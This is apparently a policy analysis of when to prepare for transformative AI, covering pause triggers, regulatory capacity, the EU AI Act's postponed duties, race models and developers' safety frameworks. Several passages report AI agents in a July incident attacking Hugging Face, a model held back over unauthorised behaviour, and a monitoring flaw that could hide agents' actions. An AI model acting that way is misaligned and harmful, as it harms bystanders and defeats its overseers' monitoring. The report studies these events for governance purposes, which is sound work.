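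The July incident also exposed a gap in the thresholds. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was not involved, and no earlier model had been rated Critical, so the danger arose at a level where the framework did not require those safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but at the time its monitoring did not cover every research run in which models used tools.

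Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, which may be why they had more effect. But they are late warnings, because some of the harm has already happened, and people may not hear of them quickly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from May that Google reported only on 18 September. Google may have known earlier, but outsiders learned of them about four months after they happened. If danger followed six months after the warning, that delay would leave about two months to respond. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the gains from a final warning depend on certainty, which none of these events offered.

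### Since October

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October, after agents it had assigned to test its defences found weaknesses and staff fixed them. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of these could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

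OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, the company was still holding the model back and required a safety review between stages of development. This is closer to a planned trigger than the pauses prompted by incidents, because OpenAI acted on what it saw in tests before release.

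On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as a higher standard of safety and did not tie it to a new incident or published threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down and for laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

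If every developer close to the danger pauses for P days, the trigger condition relaxes to L ≤ W − D + P. If work on a safeguard like Anthropic's automated search had begun on 5 February and the danger had come on 7 August, the safeguard would have been ready 46 days late, so a six-week pause would almost have been enough. A two-year security project begun on the same day would have needed an 18-month pause.

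## When should governments build capacity, and when should they impose rules?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. To deal with this problem, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, Collingridge wanted governance that adapts to new evidence.

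The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, restates the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to undo. The report extends this worry to rules, and much of the disagreement about timing is about which is harder to reverse.

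### Precaution, patience and resilience

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until whoever wants to do it proves that it is safe. Applied to AI, it could mean a licensing system like the one for medicines. The argument for it is strongest where the activity could cause extinction, because no ordinary benefit would make up for that.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply that authoritarian countries would continue the research, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their second reply assumes that people can control the AI, which advocates of precaution doubt. Winter and Bullock object less to the EU's milder version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating.

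Governments could instead enforce existing laws and wait for demonstrated harm. The US government mostly left the early internet alone, and Winter and Bullock think this looks wise in hindsight. The personal computer made a 1992 law on home taping obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Sarma and colleagues add that some drawbacks of premature rules are hard to see. Compliance costs favour large companies over startups, restrictions can hamper defensive uses of AI, and the research that rules prevent can't be counted. But waiting for harm works only if the first serious harm is small enough to learn from, and Winter and Bullock observe that few people would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

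In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a third approach, making society more resilient without relying on forecasts of AGI. A hospital with tested backups, for example, can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI system carried it out. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the point that a new capability may not help attackers much if practical barriers stop them from using it. Resilience depends less on when AGI arrives than the other approaches do, but backups still take time to install, and resilience offers little protection against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

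### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Their published essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
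- The capacity to govern it takes years to build, so governments can't wait until it exists.

A preview that Winter and Bullock put online listed a fifth assumption, that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. The published essay drops it, so pessimists can accept the case for building capacity. But the other half of the plan is to hold off on strict rules, and the essay still bases that half on a rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm. A pessimist could accept the four remaining assumptions and want strict rules as well as capacity.

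The table sets out their main proposals and the drawbacks they concede.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Drawback they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Developers send sensitive safety information to a government agency and publish the rest | Publication can reveal trade secrets, and reporting could become onerous |
| Audits | Outsiders check a developer's safety policy and whether the developer follows it | A heavier burden than reporting |
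| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law | Frivolous lawsuits and leaked secrets |
| Flexible rules | An agency, instead of the legislature, defines which AI models a law covers | Less democratic accountability |
| Testing | Governments evaluate models and support independent evaluators | None |
| Security | Governments set voluntary standards for protecting AI models from theft | None |
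| Hiring | Higher pay, faster recruitment and a reserve of private experts for emergencies | Cost to taxpayers |
| State laws | Congress leaves them in force until it has a federal replacement | Inconsistent rules between states |

California's SB 1047, the AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the case for flexible rules. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated it much faster. But an earlier draft let regulators update the definition, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups, which suggests that flexibility made the bill harder to pass.

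Rules may also last longer if they concern what AI can do instead of how it works. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) discusses the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who would focus on capabilities. He is sceptical of banning particular AI techniques because they have many uses and don't correspond neatly to particular harms.

Capacity can shorten two parts of the trigger condition in the last section, the delay in noticing a danger and the lead time of the response. A government with its own testers may notice a danger sooner, and one that already has trained staff and legal powers can respond faster.

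### Are the burdens negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. Reporting comes closest to meeting that standard. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Those emails would have contained safety test results and details of security measures, so the main burden is the testing and security work itself. The leading developers already do much of this work voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the rule without opposing the idea.

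Whistleblower protection also costs little, and some leading developers have asked for audits.

The claim is weakest for security. Winter and Bullock suggest making their voluntary standards a condition of federal grants and contracts, which would in practice make them compulsory for companies that depend on that money. Good security is also expensive, and a standard requiring monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's would noticeably raise costs. Testing could also burden developers if governments made them wait for the results before releasing a model.

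The public cost isn't negligible either. Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money, staff time or political capital governments put into these measures. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $2 trillion for a $100 million agency. But the agency would break even if success were worth only $2 billion, so their conclusion holds despite the exaggeration.

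The same reasoning doesn't apply to political effort or skilled staff, because both are scarce. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill on whistleblowers may take the place of one on security. AI safety organisations are already short of experienced people, and a government would hire some of its new experts from them.

Capacity can also disappear. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect, because officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock therefore want Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, in law and increase its funding. They say its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much as the center does now.

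Winter and Bullock deliberately leave emergency powers out of the capacities they recommend. These powers would let a government act fastest if AI escaped human control, but officials could abuse them, and Winter and Bullock cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example. Their plan therefore doesn't provide the off switch that MIRI wants. That may be the right choice, but it means a government could follow the whole plan and still lack the legal power to stop a dangerous project.

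### When adoption is hard to reverse

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology proves to have very harmful uses. Some sectors that have adopted the technology then can't switch back, and they go on suffering the damage.

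Society learns by watching whether the disaster comes. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is the dangerous kind, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. After *t* years, the probability is:

μ = 0.2·e^(−0.05t)/(0.2·e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain in output this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

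N − O > μ·λ·η·[O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. λ is the yearly chance of disaster if the technology is dangerous (5%), and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back (50%). The discount rate, ρ, is 4%. The damage is δ times the sector's output with the new technology, and δ ranges from one to five across sectors.

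Both technologies start equally productive, and the old one grows by 2% a year. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows the best adoption rate for two growth rates of the new technology.

| Years without disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted it, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
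| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Surprisingly, the economy should take longer to fully adopt the faster-growing technology. The damage grows with the technology's output, and the formula adds up all future damage by dividing the first year's net damage by ρ − g_N. The total damage from being stuck is therefore about 71 times the first year's net damage at 2.6% growth, and 500 times at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology is still worth adopting earlier in the safest sectors, because it overtakes the old one sooner.

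This result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The pace is slow because sectors may be unable to switch back. If they had only a 10% chance of getting stuck, full adoption of the slower-growing technology would take about 22 years instead of 43. If sectors could always switch back, they should all adopt it almost at once.

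Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about a technology at the same rate however many sectors use it. This makes waiting much more attractive, because a country can grow more confident that a technology is safe while hardly using it. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. If people learned only from use, waiting would teach them nothing, and it would be better to try the technology in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to future work. Government testing of the kind Winter and Bullock propose would make this assumption about learning more realistic, since testers can find some dangers before the public uses a system.

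The model is also limited as a guide to transformative AI because it has no rival countries and the disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology. AI can also do damage while developers are still building or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and slower adoption by other industries wouldn't prevent that.

Without government intervention, companies adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. In an example where the damage is four times a company's output but the company counts only half of it, full adoption comes after about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after about 40 instead of 59 at the higher one. A tax that is the same for every sector would slow companies down, but it couldn't make the most dangerous sectors adopt last if their owners bear little of the harm, whereas a temporary ban in those sectors could.

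Acemoglu and Lensman favour early restrictions because the adoption of a technology is hard to undo. Winter and Bullock favour restraint in regulating because regulation is also hard to undo. Both arguments concern option value, and each can be right about different rules. Early restrictions make most sense when the technology would be hard to give up and the restriction expires unless legislators renew it. Winter and Bullock's case is strongest when a company could withdraw a product quickly but the law would be difficult to repeal.

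### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications. Euronews (2025) reported on 19 November 2025 that the European Commission was proposing to delay these duties as part of a plan to simplify its digital laws. By 29 July 2026 the changes were in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That was four days before the main duties would have begun. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates:

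| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state has at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards turn the law's requirements into practical procedures, and that the EU wanted companies to have them before the duties began. The law firm COBALT adds that the systems for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines were unfinished.

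This delay looks much more like a result of late implementation than of premature legislation. The EU mostly changed the dates of the duties, whereas it would probably have dropped them if they had been a mistake. It also added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, a larger role in enforcement. The postponed sandboxes are a form of capacity, and governments were not ready to provide them on time.

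The other interpretation still has some truth. Legislators set a date before they knew how long the standards would take and, given the talk of simplification, missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only days beforehand that the delay was final.

The Commission had originally proposed something closer to a trigger. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the duties would have begun once the standards were available and a transition period had passed, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The final law sets the start at that latest date. This gives companies more certainty, but the EU will face the same choice if the standards are late again.

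The episode also suggests that rules were easier to change in this case than Winter and Bullock fear, since the EU amended a major law about eight months after the Commission proposed the change. But postponing a duty may be easier than rewriting one. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates AI models instead of the companies that make them, which has caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one, and that the AI Office can't change this.

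Most of the postponed duties, such as those for software that sorts CVs, have little to do with transformative AI. National Law Review warns against treating the changes as a general pause, since many other parts of the Act keep their original dates. Planners can learn more from how long the process takes. The new date for stand-alone systems is six years and eight months after the Commission's first proposal in April 2021, more than twice the three years that this report took as a minimum for law.

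A similar law proposed in December 2026 would apply from August 2033. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about a 28% chance of arriving before then. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would expect it to arrive well before the law applied.

### State laws and the forecasts

American states have passed laws faster than Congress. Winter and Bullock describe California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as mainly transparency laws. They require developers of the most capable models to publish safety policies much like those many already publish voluntarily. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so on nearly every forecast it will be in force before transformative AI arrives. But publishing a policy doesn't stop a developer from building anything, so having the law in force by then is only a modest achievement.

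Audits would do more, because they would let outsiders check whether developers follow their policies. Under Illinois's SB 315, they would start in 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the first audits may come too late to influence how developers build such systems. On Ord's forecast, however, the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2028 is only about 4%.

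An earlier start date for audits might not have helped much. Winter and Bullock would introduce audits only after reporting and transparency rules are working, and auditors need training, standards and secure access to confidential information. Europe's experience suggests that if these aren't ready by 2028, legislators will be tempted to postpone the audits. A state that wants audits to begin on time should therefore be training auditors and settling standards in 2027.

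Congress could also remove the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a proposal that would originally have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because it offered no federal rules in return, and because Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have repealed the ban or replaced the state laws soon. They think Congress should override a state requirement only after deciding on a federal policy for the same problem.

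### What governments have to prepare in advance

Sarma and colleagues' advice to match responses to different kinds of evidence requires governments to prepare in different ways. Security policy should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone releases them. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to unreleased models and people who can test them. Sarma and colleagues would plan this work around the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing programme too soon.

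Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before they expand unemployment benefits or retraining, but the programmes, money and legal authority they would need can take years to arrange. A legislature could set up benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and decide how large to make them once it sees how AI affects employment. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that even this might not be enough if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, since there might be no comparable jobs for people to retrain for.

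Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about automatic triggers than Karnofsky is. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement has caused a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues would have governments reassess their plans when AI reaches certain milestones, such as completing several-week software projects without human help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments can promise this more easily than they can promise to act, but they will have no response ready if officials can't agree on what the evidence means.

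Their review is a synthesis that language models mostly drafted under human direction, so its advice is judgment rather than new evidence. Much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines, so they advise governments to start now with whatever they can do quickly. A government that expects transformative AI in 2027 has no time for another AI Act, but it could still send more staff to an existing testing body, negotiate access to unreleased models and share what it learns with allies.

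## What happens when AI developers prepare at different speeds?

Good safeguards at one AI developer protect everyone, including its rivals' customers, which makes them what economists call a public good. The developer pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it has reason to prepare less than would be best for the world.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual contributions to public goods combine in different ways. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so raising any other wall achieves nothing. He called this a weakest-link public good.

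AI safety only partly resembles the island. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The table shows what happens as they reduce their risks.

| Risk at developer A | Risk at developer B | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
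| 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

Reducing A's risk from 10% to 2% lowers the combined risk by 7.2 percentage points, but even eliminating A's risk entirely could not bring the total below 10%. Suppose A has reached 2% and the next unit of effort would halve the risk at either developer. That effort would lower the combined risk by 0.9 points at A and by 4.9 points at B, more than five times as much.

A usually can't spend that effort at B because it has no authority over B's staff or training runs. A can publish its safety research, but B decides whether to use it. Agreeing on a common pace may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

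One careful developer also makes less difference when there are many others. If five developers each carry a 10% risk, the combined risk is 41%, and lowering one developer's risk to 2% reduces the combined risk only to 36%.

### A race that only one team wins

In the example above, every developer's risk counts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite extreme, in which only the first team to build a very powerful AI matters.

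Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

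A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times the cut. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the first of these three results, all of which have a maximum of 1:

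- If nobody knows any capabilities, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest.

The next table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
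|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. It falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

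Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Today's developers publish many test scores, so their situation is probably closest to the last column. In that column, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and halving enmity doubles the level of safety it can maintain with the same lead.

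All the teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* includes no way to enforce such an agreement, but the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) can be used to calculate the benefit of one. With two teams, enmity of 1 and publicly known capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both took full precautions and kept the same chances of winning.

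### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each team feels the same enmity towards all its rivals, knows exactly how safe its precautions make it, and goes straight to the equilibrium instead of responding to other teams over time. In the model, a team can also become safer only by slowing down, not by spending money or doing safety work years before. That makes the model a poor guide to when a developer should start preparing, though it helps explain why a developer might later set its preparations aside.

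*To regulate or not* (2019) adds time by modelling development as a race over many rounds. Safe developers receive a smaller payoff in each round and move more slowly. Unsafe developers move faster, but may suffer a disaster during the race and lose what they have gained. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which seriously limits how well it applies to AI. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a bystander.

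Newer work casts doubt on the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a common disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but will not race if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to maintain when they cannot see each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because teams in the older model race only once, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can respond to a rival that speeds up, though only if they can see that it has.

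An experiment suggests that developers who fall behind are the most likely to compromise safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. People playing a simple game may not behave like the board of an AI company, but the finding is a reason to watch trailing developers as well as the leaders.

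### How uneven preparation is

The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July. A panel of independent experts graded nine companies on a US school scale, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
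| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral, Europe's top AI company, came last although the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety. Rankings can change quickly. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

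The index's grades for the nine companies' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, average about a D+. Four companies got between C- and B-, three got a D or D-, and two failed. The reviewers also found that the better-prepared companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

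A good framework doesn't guarantee good practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

eWEEK cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs, since they mix technical work with governance and transparency. A company that publishes a lot can also score higher than an equally careful rival that publishes little. The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral party either, since it published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as that between a C+ and an F, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes progress on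 responsible AI as uneven and slower than deployment.

A failing grade matters more when the company's models are more capable. A careless developer with weak models adds little catastrophic risk today. But if its models catch up with the leaders' a year later, its safeguards need to be ready by then, however well prepared the leaders were.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

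Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and published risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

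The company gave several reasons. It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus about the risks, but that had not happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to a binary trigger that would bind the company in advance.

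The argument about competitors can be correct, as another illustrative example shows. Suppose only the first developer to build transformative AI affects the overall risk. A careful developer has a 2% risk, its rival has a 10% risk, and each is equally likely to be first, so the overall risk is 6%. If the careful developer pauses and halves its own risk, the overall risk falls to 5.5%, provided its chance of being first doesn't change. But if the pause reduces that chance to below 44%, the overall risk rises.

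This argument against pausing depends on the rival being much less careful. If the rival's risk were also 2%, the pause would help even if it made the careful developer much less likely to win. Any company that believes it is the most careful can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* shows in its title why the change attracted criticism. Anthropic dropped the promise when competition made it hard to keep, which is mainly when such a promise is useful. Axios saw the wider retreat from such promises as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. The effects may reach beyond one company because, according to GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

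By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times after version 3.0. Karnofsky had expected developers to rewrite their early commitments, but frequent revision makes the policy less useful to a rival deciding whether it can safely slow down too.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused some training later in the year. But it decided on those pauses at the time, so competitors could not have planned around them.

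### Proposals for a common pace

How long a developer can wait without falling behind depends on its rivals. If it needs six months to make a model safe and has a three-month lead, pausing alone for six months puts it three months behind. If its rivals also pause for three months, it can finish the work and still be level with them.

Amodei argued for this kind of coordination in his September essay, which linked to an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was beginning to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

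He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning for a late pause.

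Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

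Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about AI that causes harm during testing, or that developers use internally to build its successor.

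Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He might be right if every company were equally willing to delay, but the Safety Index gives little reason to assume that they are.

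### Evaluators inside the companies

A company could take only the first of Amodei's steps on its own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

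Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval before it publishes its review. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid causing them too much trouble.

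Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but concluded that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", since the companies have valuable secrets to protect. Evaluators can still make an agreement easier to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more willing to hold back if it can tell whether its rival is doing so, and an evaluator could confirm that the rival is holding back without revealing how its models work.

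### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. None of these four commitments limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach.

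The accord could still raise the standards of its least careful signatories, where the earlier example suggests effort does the most good. But of the three companies that failed the Safety Index, only xAI signed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a loophole in the provisions for outside audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. A company that picks a lenient auditor could satisfy the accord without becoming any safer.

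Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table shows how far the main proposals had progressed by then.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | METR at work since October, with findings published in November |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Promised in September, with publication rights still contentious in October |
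| Accord: internal team and outside auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum internal standards | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: first board committee review | Companies "will aim" for 31 January 2027 |
| Legal limits on the pace of development | Proposed by Amodei |
| Cooperation with China | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei described five elements of a possible US law. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, the law would include speed limits on AI that improves itself and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now and may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'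 on AI*.

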